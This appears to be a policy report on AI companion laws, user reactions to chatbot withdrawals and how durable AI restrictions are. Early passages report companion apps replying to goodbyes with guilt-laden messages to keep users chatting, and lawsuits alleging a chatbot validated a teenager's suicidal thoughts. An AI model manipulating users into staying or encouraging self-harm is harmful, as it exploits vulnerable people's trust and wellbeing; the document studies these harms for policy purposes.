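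Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the same problem separating cause from effect when they surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively, but people with few friends were more likely to use it that way.

The causal evidence about particular designs is better. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues studied how popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by expressing hurt or hinting at a secret. In experiments with 3,300 adults, such replies led to up to 14 times as many further messages as a plain farewell. This shows that companies can increase use through design, although some participants got angry and said they wanted to leave the app.

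The most serious evidence comes from individual deaths. Adam Raine's parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, brought a similar case against Character.AI. Chat records can show what a chatbot wrote, but not whether the child would have lived without it. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Because ChatGPT has so many users, it will talk to very many people in crisis whether or not it caused the crisis, and its replies could help or harm them.

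### What the main rules require

Rules on AI companions can be access bans, feature limits or disclosure duties. A feature limit leaves the product available but forbids certain behaviours or design choices, and a disclosure duty only requires the company to tell users something. Most companion laws combine at least two of these. They place the duty on companies and do not penalise users.

| Rule | Start date | For minors | For adults | Highest fine or damages |
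|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | No virtual partners or relatives | Companions allowed, but companies must not induce dependence | 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Break reminders and limits on sexual content | Companions allowed, with disclosure | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher |
| California, SB 1119 | Mostly 1 July 2027 | Time limits and limits on behaviour | Companions allowed without the child limits once the company knows the user's age | $15,000 per child for each intentional violation, plus damages for actual harm |
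| New York, S9051B | 1 January 2027 | No use of twelve "unsafe" features | All features allowed after an age check | $25,000 per violation, plus damages |
| US Congress, GUARD Act | Proposed | No companions at all | Companions allowed after an age check | $250,000 per violation |

### China's limits for everyone

China's rules cover services that imitate a person's character and provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and education, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Companies must not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18. A child under 14 needs a parent's consent to use any other companion service. Children aged 14 to 17 may use one without consent, but only in a "minor mode" with time limits, and parents must be able to block particular characters.

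The rules also restrict what companies may do to adults. A man of 40 may have a virtual girlfriend, but the company must not design her to replace his real relationships or make him addicted. If he shows signs of excessive dependence, the company has to remind him that he is talking to AI and display a notice after every two hours of continuous use. When he asks to leave, it must end the conversation promptly, which would rule out many of the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

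It is hard to tell when a warm character breaks these rules, which forbid "excessively catering to users" in ways that induce dependence. A user who talks to a companion every evening may depend on it or just enjoy it. Just Security criticises the system's considerable ambiguity.

The fines are small for a large company, but the authorities can also order it to stop offering the service. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment before listing it, so the government can enforce much of the law through a few intermediaries. Latham & Watkins thinks the rules probably do not apply to providers based abroad.

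CGTN (2026) reports that an official at China's internet regulator accepted that humanlike AI can help with education and the care of older people. The official justified the rules by citing concerns about children's mental well-being, data security and bias.

### California's three attempts

California's first companion law, SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), mainly requires disclosure. It defines a companion as a chatbot that gives humanlike responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it human, and must have a procedure for referring suicidal users to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also display a break reminder every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

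The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not how the company markets it, so it could include a general assistant. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* warns that the distinction between a companion and a functional chatbot may not always be clear.

In the same session, the legislature passed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering a companion to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of listed harms, such as encouraging self-harm or putting the child's approval above factual accuracy. No developer can guarantee every reply of a language model, so technology companies argued that they would have to exclude all minors. Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that the bill might unintentionally become a total ban for minors, and vetoed it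 in October 2025. He promised to work on another bill the following year.

The result was SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Raine. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Instead of the impossible guarantee, the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support or using excessive praise. By default, a child can chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot can't draw on earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings, although the memory rule is looser for those aged 16 and 17.

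Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators must alert parents to a threat of self-harm, but the law's text lets an operator connect the child directly to a crisis helpline instead. Large operators must have an independent audit by 2029, while operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

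The new law also deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, apparently from 1 January 2027. Most of the replacement rules begin six months later, so the three-hour reminders would lapse in between.

An operator that excludes children avoids most of these duties, though it must still check ages and explain publicly how. A small company might decide this is cheaper than building a separate version for children. The law could therefore lead to access bans that the legislature did not order.

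### New York's twelve forbidden features

New York's earlier companion law required disclosure and a crisis procedure, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, goes much further. Its text, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers almost any generative AI system that holds a conversation, including general assistants. It exempts business tools, and customer service or research bots that can't discuss anything else.

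Six of the twelve forbidden features make up most of what people would recognise as a companion. The chatbot must not:

- suggest that it is a person or character who is human, alive or able to feel human emotions
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- present its output as personal opinions or emotional appeals
- flatter the user
- ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings
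- use health or other personal information that the user gave it more than 12 hours earlier, or in any previous session

Another four forbid sexually explicit material, promoting self-harm or drug abuse, encouraging secrecy or isolation, and putting engagement before safety. Of the last two, one forbids deceiving minors about whether the chatbot is a machine, and the other forbids any similar feature that the state's attorney general adds by regulation.

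A 15-year-old may therefore still ask ChatGPT about algebra, but it can't act as her friend or remember the next day that she was sad. This is formally a limit on features, but it works almost like an access ban for someone who wants a companion.

The law also applies to users whose age the company has not checked, so an adult who refuses an age check gets the same restricted chatbot as a child. Companies can accept a user's word that they are under 18 but not that they are an adult. Companies must offer more than one way to check age, including one that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

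Legislators softened the bill in some ways before passing it. The first version, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me". It would also have let injured people sue, and if a user harmed themselves after a chatbot encouraged it, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed. Under the final law, only the attorney general can sue, although a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. But legislators made the rule on flattery stricter. The first version forbade flattery only if the chatbot put it before the user's safety.

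### Other states and Congress

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with companion laws by June 2026, but named only eleven. All of the laws require crisis procedures and reminders that the chatbot is not human.

| States | Reminder for adults | Reminder for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
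| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | None at fixed intervals | Every three hours |

Most of these states also restrict sexual or romantic conversations with minors. Some require age checks, while others apply the limits only if the company knows or should know that the user is a minor. Hawaii's legislature had sent a bill to its governor by June, and Arizona's governor had vetoed one.

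The federal GUARD Act would be the clearest access ban. A substitute text of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) would require companies to freeze every existing companion account on the day the law takes effect and restore it only after the user proves they are an adult. Minors could not use companions, even with a parent's consent. Every chatbot, companion or not, would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is AI.

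The bill defines a companion partly by whether it simulates an emotional relationship while responding to a user's "emotional disclosures". A general assistant that comforts a grieving teenager could meet that definition. Its maker would then have to exclude minors or make the assistant more detached.

Congress has several competing proposals. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced a bill in June 2026 that emphasises safety, privacy and parents' powers, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In August a Senate committee approved four child-safety proposals, some of them covering chatbots. These conflict with a House of Representatives package that several senators called "toothless", as Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports. Any bill that Congress does not pass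 before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. The GUARD Act would leave in place state laws that protect users at least as well.

### Support and objections

Very few legislators have opposed limits for children. California's Senate gave SB 1119 final approval by 39 votes to 0, and New York's Assembly also voted unanimously for its bill. Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill there, said that legislators had to regulate chatbots to prevent more deaths like Raine's, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

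The industry is more divided. Technology and business groups opposed New York's bill, but OpenAI supported California's. Parsons (2026), in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law*, explains that companies that pay for safety controls generally want their competitors to face the same requirements. Companies can also support a law while trying to narrow it. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to get some of their key products exempted from state rules.

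The free-speech objection is strongest against rules on what a chatbot may express. Under New York's wording, a chatbot could break the law by telling a 17-year-old that it prefers *Hamlet* to *Macbeth*, which is a personal opinion. A history app in which Abraham Lincoln answers questions might also break it by presenting a character who seems alive. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that the law's broad terms raise questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

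The US Supreme Court has ruled both ways on laws that limit what minors can access. In 2011 it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, because games are protected speech and children have a right to receive it. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography websites, even though the checks also burden adults. Most conversations with AI companions are not pornographic, so the Texas ruling may not protect a law that covers those conversations.

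Courts have also not resolved whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it does at that early stage of the Setzer case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a higher court could consider the question. A disclosure duty is easier to defend than New York's limits because it requires a company to state a simple fact and doesn't restrict the rest of the conversation.

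Privacy objections to age checks concern adults as much as children. People tell companions about illnesses, affairs and fears, and an age check can link those conversations to a real name. New York requires companies to delete age-check data after use, with some exceptions for other laws. California relies first on an age bracket from the phone's operating system or app store, so the chatbot company doesn't need to see an identity document. But whoever sets up the phone enters the age, so a child who sets up their own can enter a false one. Australia's social media rule involves the same trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

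Crisis rules raise a different privacy problem, because a company has to analyse a child's conversations to notice that the child is in danger. Parents may want that, but a teenager who expects the chatbot to tell their parents may stop confiding in it. California's law tries to limit this risk by requiring companies to warn children that a parent may be told, and by forbidding notifications that could put the child in serious danger.

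In September 2026, Parsons predicted that groups would bring free-speech challenges if states passed more restrictive AI laws. New York passed such a law six weeks later.

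## What users did when AI companions and chatbots were withdrawn

Most companion laws are very new, but governments and companies have been taking chatbots, or parts of them, away from existing users since 2023, and researchers have recorded some of the reactions. Users can try to reach a chatbot that one country has blocked, because it still runs elsewhere, but not one that its company has removed everywhere.

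### Italy's orders against Replika and ChatGPT

In early February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company behind the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' personal data, which the app can't work without. The Garante was worried about children and emotionally fragile people, and the app had no real age check. In 2025 the Garante fined the company €5 million.

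Italy then blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, citing privacy, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy notices and starting to ask users to confirm their age.

The block was sudden and affected only one country, so economists could use it as an experiment. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) compared Italian programmers with programmers in other European countries on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The two groups had worked at a similar pace on the business days before the block, and no gap appeared on the Friday of the announcement or over the weekend. Italian output fell by about half on the next two working days, then recovered. Searches for VPNs and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, both rose. People apparently got round the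 block within days but lost working time doing so.

A fall of half is surprisingly large for a tool that was four months old, and later estimates are smaller. *Beyond Code* (2025) puts the immediate loss of productivity at 8.7% and adds that VPN use would hide part of the effect. If a third of the affected programmers had kept their access through a VPN, for example, an average loss of 8.7% would mean a loss of about 13% for the rest. The 2024 study found that experienced programmers did less routine work during the block, while less experienced ones briefly produced more. Programmers could still lawfully use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, as a substitute.

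The Italian evidence shows that evasion can begin almost at once when the product still exists abroad. It is less clear how long evasion would have lasted, since the block ended after four weeks. A search for "VPN" also does not prove that the person then used one.

### China's closures in 2026

China's companion rules, in force since 15 July 2026, still allow adults to have virtual partners. But three companies closed the feature that let users of any age create and talk to characters in their large general assistants. Tencent closed it in Yuanbao on 30 June, and Alibaba and ByteDance closed it in Qianwen and Doubao in July. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) explains that the characters removed from Qianwen and Doubao were built for role play, language practice and story writing, unlike AI agents that book or shop for the user.

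The timing suggests that the rules influenced the closures, but it doesn't prove that they caused each one. Doubao told its users only that it was making a "product adjustment", according to *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026). An industry observer told Ma and Zhang that the companies may have wanted both to comply and to spend less on a feature with little commercial future.

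Several dedicated companion apps stayed open with new restrictions. Xingye required a guardian's details before a minor could use it and locked minors out between 10 pm and 6 am. ByteDance's Maoxiang added reminders after two hours and blocked some interactions for minors. ByteDance also owns Doubao, whose closure notice suggested Maoxiang to people who wanted to create new characters. The company was therefore leaving the business in one app while keeping it in another, which the text of the rules did not require.

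The best account of what users did is *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), in which Yuan, Wang and colleagues studied discussions from 10 April to 10 August on the Chinese social network RedNote. They searched for posts about the closures, used a language model to discard irrelevant ones and drew a sample of 120 from the remaining 1,556. By the time they collected the full discussions, 31 had disappeared. They read the other 89 closely, along with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies.

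Some users kept their original companion's account and data, hoping the company would restore the companion. Others moved the companion to another service by copying its description and old conversations, or rebuilt it with a model they controlled more directly. A few said goodbye, cancelled their subscriptions or tried other people's characters. Many combined these responses, for example by talking to a copy while they waited for the original.

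Users were often disappointed by copies of their companions. One said that a companion no longer knew their shared past and referred to events that had never happened. Another said the companion used the same affectionate words without the warmth, and a third compared the move to losing a lover twice. A replacement could have the same name and conversation archive and still seem like a stranger, because a different model wrote its replies. But one user reported talking naturally with a moved companion that still knew the details of earlier conversations, and another felt that a rebuilt companion had truly returned.

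Rebuilding also took skill, money and equipment. When someone recommended running a companion at home, another user answered that they didn't own a computer. Those who rented access to a company's model had only switched suppliers, as some of them pointed out.

Users responded to the closures by sharing tools for saving conversations, complaining to consumer agencies and calling for boycotts. They argued about whether to leave bad reviews for Maoxiang to pressure ByteDance, since that might hurt people who had companions on the app. Some called those who moved to Maoxiang traitors. Several said they would have accepted identity checks or reasonable fees if they could have kept their companions, so they objected more to removal than to regulation.

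Yuan and colleagues can't say how common any of these responses was. People who gave up had little reason to post, and posts from after the closures were the most likely to be missing from the sample. Yuan and colleagues also report users' theories about the companies' motives without claiming they are correct. In September some users were still describing an "emotional void", according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), and Doubao had promised to keep their old conversations only until 15 October.

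### Replika and GPT-4o

Replika removed erotic role play in February 2023, within weeks of the Italian order. The order concerned Italian users' data, but the company removed the feature in other countries too. De Freitas and colleagues found that users mourned as if the companion had become someone else, even though the app and their accounts still worked. In late March the company restored the old version, but only for people who had joined before 1 February.

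OpenAI went through a similar dispute without any order from a regulator. In August 2025 it introduced GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, although free users no longer had that choice.

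Attachment was only one reason users protested. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts and found that 402 (27%) expressed a personal bond with the model. Other users relied on it for creative or professional work, or resented losing the right to choose. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) found the same mixture in Japanese and English comments. One Japanese user had cried all morning over a lost friend, and an English-speaking user thought the new model reasoned badly.

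A more capable model could satisfy the second of those users but probably not the first. Many protesters called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared several generations of OpenAI's models and concluded that they were about equally empathetic. If so, some users missed a familiar manner that empathy tests do not measure.

### Character.AI's ban on chat for under-18s

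On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company first limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit gradually. The company cited questions from regulators and was also facing several lawsuits from families. eSafety's *Character.AI* confirms that minors could still make videos and stories with the characters.

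Character.AI was giving up some of its most engaged users. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, found that half of the most engaged users on its official forum on the chat service Discord were aged 13 to 17. The chief executive still said that it "wasn't a very hard decision". Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that some heavy users got a grace period of several weeks, with an hour of chat.

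Many teenagers were upset, but some were relieved. TechCrunch quoted one on Reddit who was angry about the ban but also happy, because it might finally end their addiction to AI. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) found similar ambivalence in 3,930 Reddit posts. A program had judged from the text that the writers were probably teenagers, but some may have been adults. They often supported limits for minors but objected to a sudden and total ban. One wrote that they could recreate a character on another service, but that it would not feel like the same companion. Another had built a replacement platform because they found waiting for access to return unbearable.

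There are no good figures on how many teenagers moved to other apps or passed as adults. Character.AI's total audience shrank from more than 20 million monthly users before the ban to about 12 million in October 2026, a figure that 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026) takes from Reuters. But other changes could also have driven people away. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) records that the company deleted copyrighted characters and introduced a new model that many users found repetitive.

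Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026 and agreed to sell some assets to Disney for $20 million, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* mentions the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths and injuries. Twelve million people used the product, but the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

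### Thirty disruptions compared

Do and colleagues collected 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or ended an AI companion. They covered 19 platforms, including three general assistants and Moxie, a robot for young children. In 11 cases a character, a model or the whole service disappeared. The others ranged from new limits on chat to an app's removal from Apple's App Store.

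The cause was safety or compliance in 15 of the 30 cases and commercial or organisational problems in 11. Compliance here includes obeying app stores and copyright owners as well as governments. People who lose a companion are therefore about as likely to lose it because of a company's finances or product plans as because of a safety rule.

The researchers rated each case high or low on four dimensions of risk, using only facts that a company could know before it acted.

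| Dimension | Rated high if | Cases rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | The change removes or sharply restricts something that sustains the relationship | 22 |
| Population vulnerability | It directly affects an especially vulnerable group, such as children | 9 |
| Communication deficit | The company doesn't explain the change adequately beforehand | 20 |
| Transition-support deficit | The company offers no practical help, such as a way to save conversations | 22 |

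They then looked for signs of distress on Reddit. For 19 of the cases, they gathered about 7.1 million posts and comments from forums about the affected products, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used software trained on mental health forums to label each one for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and a separate word list to measure the emotional tone and intensity of language about grief.

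An interrupted time series estimates what would have happened without the event by extending the earlier trend. In simplified form, the model was:

Expression on a given day = usual level + earlier trend + movements in comparison forums + jump at the change + new daily trend after it

The comparison forums discussed films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa assistant. If anxiety also rose there, the model's estimate of the increase due to losing the companion would be smaller.

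On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety jumped by 10.1% when the change began. The odds rose by 5.8% for stress and 11.5% for suicidal expression, and language about grief became more intense. These shifts are modest. If 2% of posts normally showed suicidal expression, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%. The plausible range for the change in the odds of suicidal expression runs from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 25%, and the range for grief also includes no change. The researchers kept both results because their method allows for about one finding in 20 to point in the wrong direction.

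The effects depended on the kind of change. When a change broke up the relationship, the odds of suicidal expression rose by 46% more than when it did not, with a plausible range of 10% to 91%. Loneliness also rose more in those cases, and in cases where the company offered no help with the transition. Unexpectedly, the same relationship-breaking changes made language about grief more positive in tone, which fond farewells might explain. Poor communication and user vulnerability made no clear difference to the immediate response, but 19 cases are too few to rule one out.

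Reddit posts can't show what happened to any individual. A companion's removal probably draws its most unhappy users to the forum, so the share of distressed posts could rise even if nobody's mental health got worse. Software trained on suicide forums may also misclassify a post saying that a company has killed the user's partner. The researchers usually included a change only if users had publicly complained about it, which leaves out withdrawals that people accepted calmly. Two weeks is too short to tell whether the distress lasted, although stress seems to have begun to fade within that time.

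### Which withdrawals lasted

| Withdrawal | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Government | Service back after four weeks, with changes |
| Replika's erotic role play, 2023 | Company, soon after a government order | Restored within two months, for earlier users only |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Company | Restored within days, for paying users |
| Character.AI chat for under-18s, November 2025 | Company, facing lawsuits and inquiries | Ban kept |
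| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Company | Model stayed retired |
| Doubao's characters, July 2026 | Company, as new rules began | Still closed in October |

ChatGPT's return to Italy hardly shows a ban eroding, because OpenAI had changed the service to meet the regulator's demands. Users' protests seem to have mattered at Replika and OpenAI, which were free to reverse their decisions and had paying customers to lose. Character.AI's underage users had less money to spend, and their parents' lawsuits made it risky to let them back. Users in China also protested loudly, but a company that gave in would have had to answer to the government.

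Replika and OpenAI, the two companies that gave in, both did so by making an exception for existing or paying users. Replika's exception preserved the old product for the people most attached to it. OpenAI's gave users six months to move to newer models, and the company did not back down when it withdrew GPT-4o again. The delay may have made the second removal easier, though OpenAI might have held firm anyway because so few people were using the model by then.

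Some users become attached to one companion, and for them others are poor substitutes. A teenager who chats with a dozen characters for fun can probably find others just as entertaining, but someone who has spent three years with one companion wants that companion, which another app may not be able to supply. Do and colleagues cite a study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion service that closed in 2023. Many described the loss as a death, yet tried to recreate the companion on another platform, which suggests that people will use a poor substitute when they have no better one.

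Companions differ from most things governments have banned because users become attached to a particular one. A drinker in 1925 could buy whiskey from any bootlegger, but an illegal seller can't supply a lost companion without the model and memories that made it familiar. Attached users therefore have more reason to pressure the company or government that withdrew the original to restore it than to buy a replacement. People who start using companions after a ban have no earlier one to miss, so they may accept whatever is available.

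## Which AI restrictions are most exposed and how rules can be built to last

People who would accept any AI companion don't have to wait for a company to restore one, because they can now run an AI model on an ordinary home computer. In theory, people could get around almost any ban on an AI product this way, but few companion users seem to have done so yet.

### How AI differs from alcohol and drugs

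A ban on alcohol raises its price partly because smugglers have to replace the bottles that police seize. People can download the parameters of an open-weight AI model and run it without its maker's permission, and replacing a lost copy costs almost nothing. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 4 gigabytes, about as much as a film. A ban can do little to raise the price of models that are already public, but it can make them harder to find and stop companies from offering them as convenient apps.

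Running a language model at home became practical when a programmer adapted Meta's LLaMA to run acceptably on the processors and memory most computers already have. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) reports that his project later drew contributors linked to 47 model makers and eight hardware makers. A government could pressure those companies, but it couldn't recall the copies people already own.

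General assistants make AI bans harder still, because a permitted product can do what a banned one does. ChatGPT, for example, can play a girlfriend if the user asks. *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025) surveyed 467 people with AI companions and found that 74.9% of the companions ran on general assistants, compared with 19.7% on dedicated apps. In the British survey behind *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 68% used general-purpose AI and 5% used purpose-built companions.

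Limited evidence suggests that few people run AI companions at home. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed a Reddit forum of that name and put local or open-source models at 1.3% of use, against 36.7% for ChatGPT. The named platforms account for only about half of the total, so the true share could be nearer 2.5%. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) sorted about 2,000 discussions from the same forum by topic and found only 25 that were mainly about local models, moving companions or backups.

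Both studies could miss people who run companions at home, since the forum consists mostly of ChatGPT users. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied another forum, for people who run models themselves, and found 363 posts about models for stories and role play, compared with 311 about coding assistants. It also found that cost, difficulty and weaker performance discouraged people from running their own models. Those barriers will probably shrink as hardware and small models improve.

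Far more people use open-weight models through a company's servers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to hundreds of models. Open-weight models handled about a third of the text by late 2025. Role play made up more than half of the open-weight text, but the share of people who role-play could be different because a few heavy users can produce a great deal of text. The figures show that much of the open-weight supply passes through firms that keep billing records and that a government can regulate.

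Most people also stay with a few well-known products. In a survey of 2,021 American adults, Ipsos (2026) found that 31% had used ChatGPT in the past week and 21% had used Google Gemini, while no other service exceeded 11%. Do and colleagues found 152 apps on Google Play that could provide companionship, and 79 of them had at least a million downloads. App stores, payment firms and web hosts can make such products much less convenient to use. When the companion app SpicyChat disappeared from Apple's App Store, its users had to move to the website. Another service, Janitor AI, lost access to an outside company's model because of that company's terms.

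### Eight restrictions in order of exposure

The table scores AI restrictions on the same ten features and scale used earlier for older bans (E for erosion, S for stability, M for mixed). The most exposed restriction is at the top. The court scores refer to the United States.

| Restriction | Habit | Substitute | Suppliers | Outside supply | Private use | Victim | Norms | Revenue | Duty | Courts | Confidence in rank |
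|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion ban for adults | E | M | M | E | E | M | E | M | S | E | Medium |
| School ban on students' AI use | E | M | M | E | E | E | M | M | E | S | Medium |
| Companion ban for minors | E | M | M | E | E | S | S | M | S | E | Medium |
| Ban on AI therapy | E | M | M | E | E | M | M | M | S | M | Medium |
| Limits on training the most powerful models | S | M | S | E | S | E | M | E | S | M | Low |
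| Feature limits on personas | E | S | M | E | E | M | M | M | S | E | Medium |
| Ban on tools for sexual images of real people | S | M | M | E | E | S | S | S | M | S | Medium |
| Disclosure duties | S | S | M | M | M | M | S | S | S | M | High |

The order of the rows is a judgement, because counting Es did not predict what happened to older bans. Neighbouring rows differ little in how exposed they are. A restriction can also be easy to evade but unlikely to be repealed.

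### Companion bans for adults and minors

A ban on AI companions for adults ranks as the most exposed restriction because it would restrict voters' private conversations and invite a free-speech challenge. None of the main companion laws attempts such a ban, and even China lets adults have virtual partners. Confidence in this ranking is only medium because there is no direct precedent and many people who have tried a companion may not care much about keeping it.

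A ban for minors would probably be evaded almost as much, since children can give a false age or use a general assistant instead. But it has stronger political support. Parents of children who died have campaigned for restrictions, legislators have backed these restrictions almost unanimously, and the restricted group can't vote. American courts threaten these bans more than public opinion does.

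Federal politics could also weaken state rules. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that sought to override many state AI laws, but his proposal for federal legislation exempted child safety. The federal government therefore looks less likely to override rules for children than rules for adults. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reports that six months after the order, Illinois and other states were regulating AI more.

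### School bans

New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks and devices in January 2023. The chancellor, David Banks, dropped the ban that May and said the initial fearful reaction had overlooked the technology's potential. In September 2026, Education Week reported that the city had banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students.

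The new bans may work better during lessons. Both districts now restrict phones during the school day, so students have fewer ways around a network block. Younger pupils also do more of their work with a teacher present. But schools can't supervise a teenager's homework, and in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 54% of American teenagers said they had used chatbots for schoolwork.

Detection software is a poor replacement for supervision. Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers, and the detectors wrongly labelled an average of 61% as AI-written. Newer detectors may be more accurate, but a school that relies on one still risks punishing honest students.

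School bans rank second partly because they are easy to undo. New York's chancellor ended the first such ban without a new law, and parents or teachers who find AI useful can press for exceptions one subject at a time. Bans for young children are less exposed because fewer young children use AI regularly and fewer adults think they need it.

### Bans on AI therapy

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative tasks and, with the patient's consent, some supporting work. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *State laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) counts six states with laws on the subject. It includes Utah, which regulates mental-health chatbots without banning them, but omits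 Colorado and Maine.

These laws work best against a company that advertises its chatbot as a therapist. They have a model in existing state bans on practising therapy without a licence, and licensed therapists have an interest in defending the rule. Inspectors can also check an advertisement much more easily than a private conversation.

The desire for emotional support is harder to restrict than products sold as therapy. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 10% of American adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Someone who can't afford a therapist can describe a panic attack to a general assistant that never calls itself a therapist. They can also turn to persona products, such as a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes as presenting itself as an expert in empathy and active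 listening.

A ban can even remove the more specialised product and leave the general one available. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Ash, an app designed for mental-health support, had closed to users in Illinois, and that the company behind it complained that the law left unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. The concern is reasonable, though the company had an obvious interest in raising it. In a trial of another purpose-built chatbot, Therabot, Heinz and colleagues (2025) found that users' symptoms of depression improved more than those of people on a waiting list. The trial had only 210 participants and didn't compare Therabot with a human therapist or a general assistant.

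California considered a variation that could preserve some of this supply. Senate Bill 903 would require a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice, according to *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026). This would give patients a lawful substitute, but the professional's time would make it more expensive than a chatbot and slower to answer at 3 am.

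### Limits on training the most powerful models

Regulators enforcing a limit on training would have the fewest suppliers to watch. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Most people would also have no habit to give up, because the models the limit would prevent don't exist yet.

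Revenue and outside supply, however, make limits on developing better AI models much harder to sustain. AI companies expect to earn a great deal from these models, and governments want them for economic growth and defence. If one country stops developing them, another may gain an advantage. A state can also break an agreement in secret. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons while running a very large biological weapons programme, and a defector's account in 1989 gave Western governments much of their evidence.

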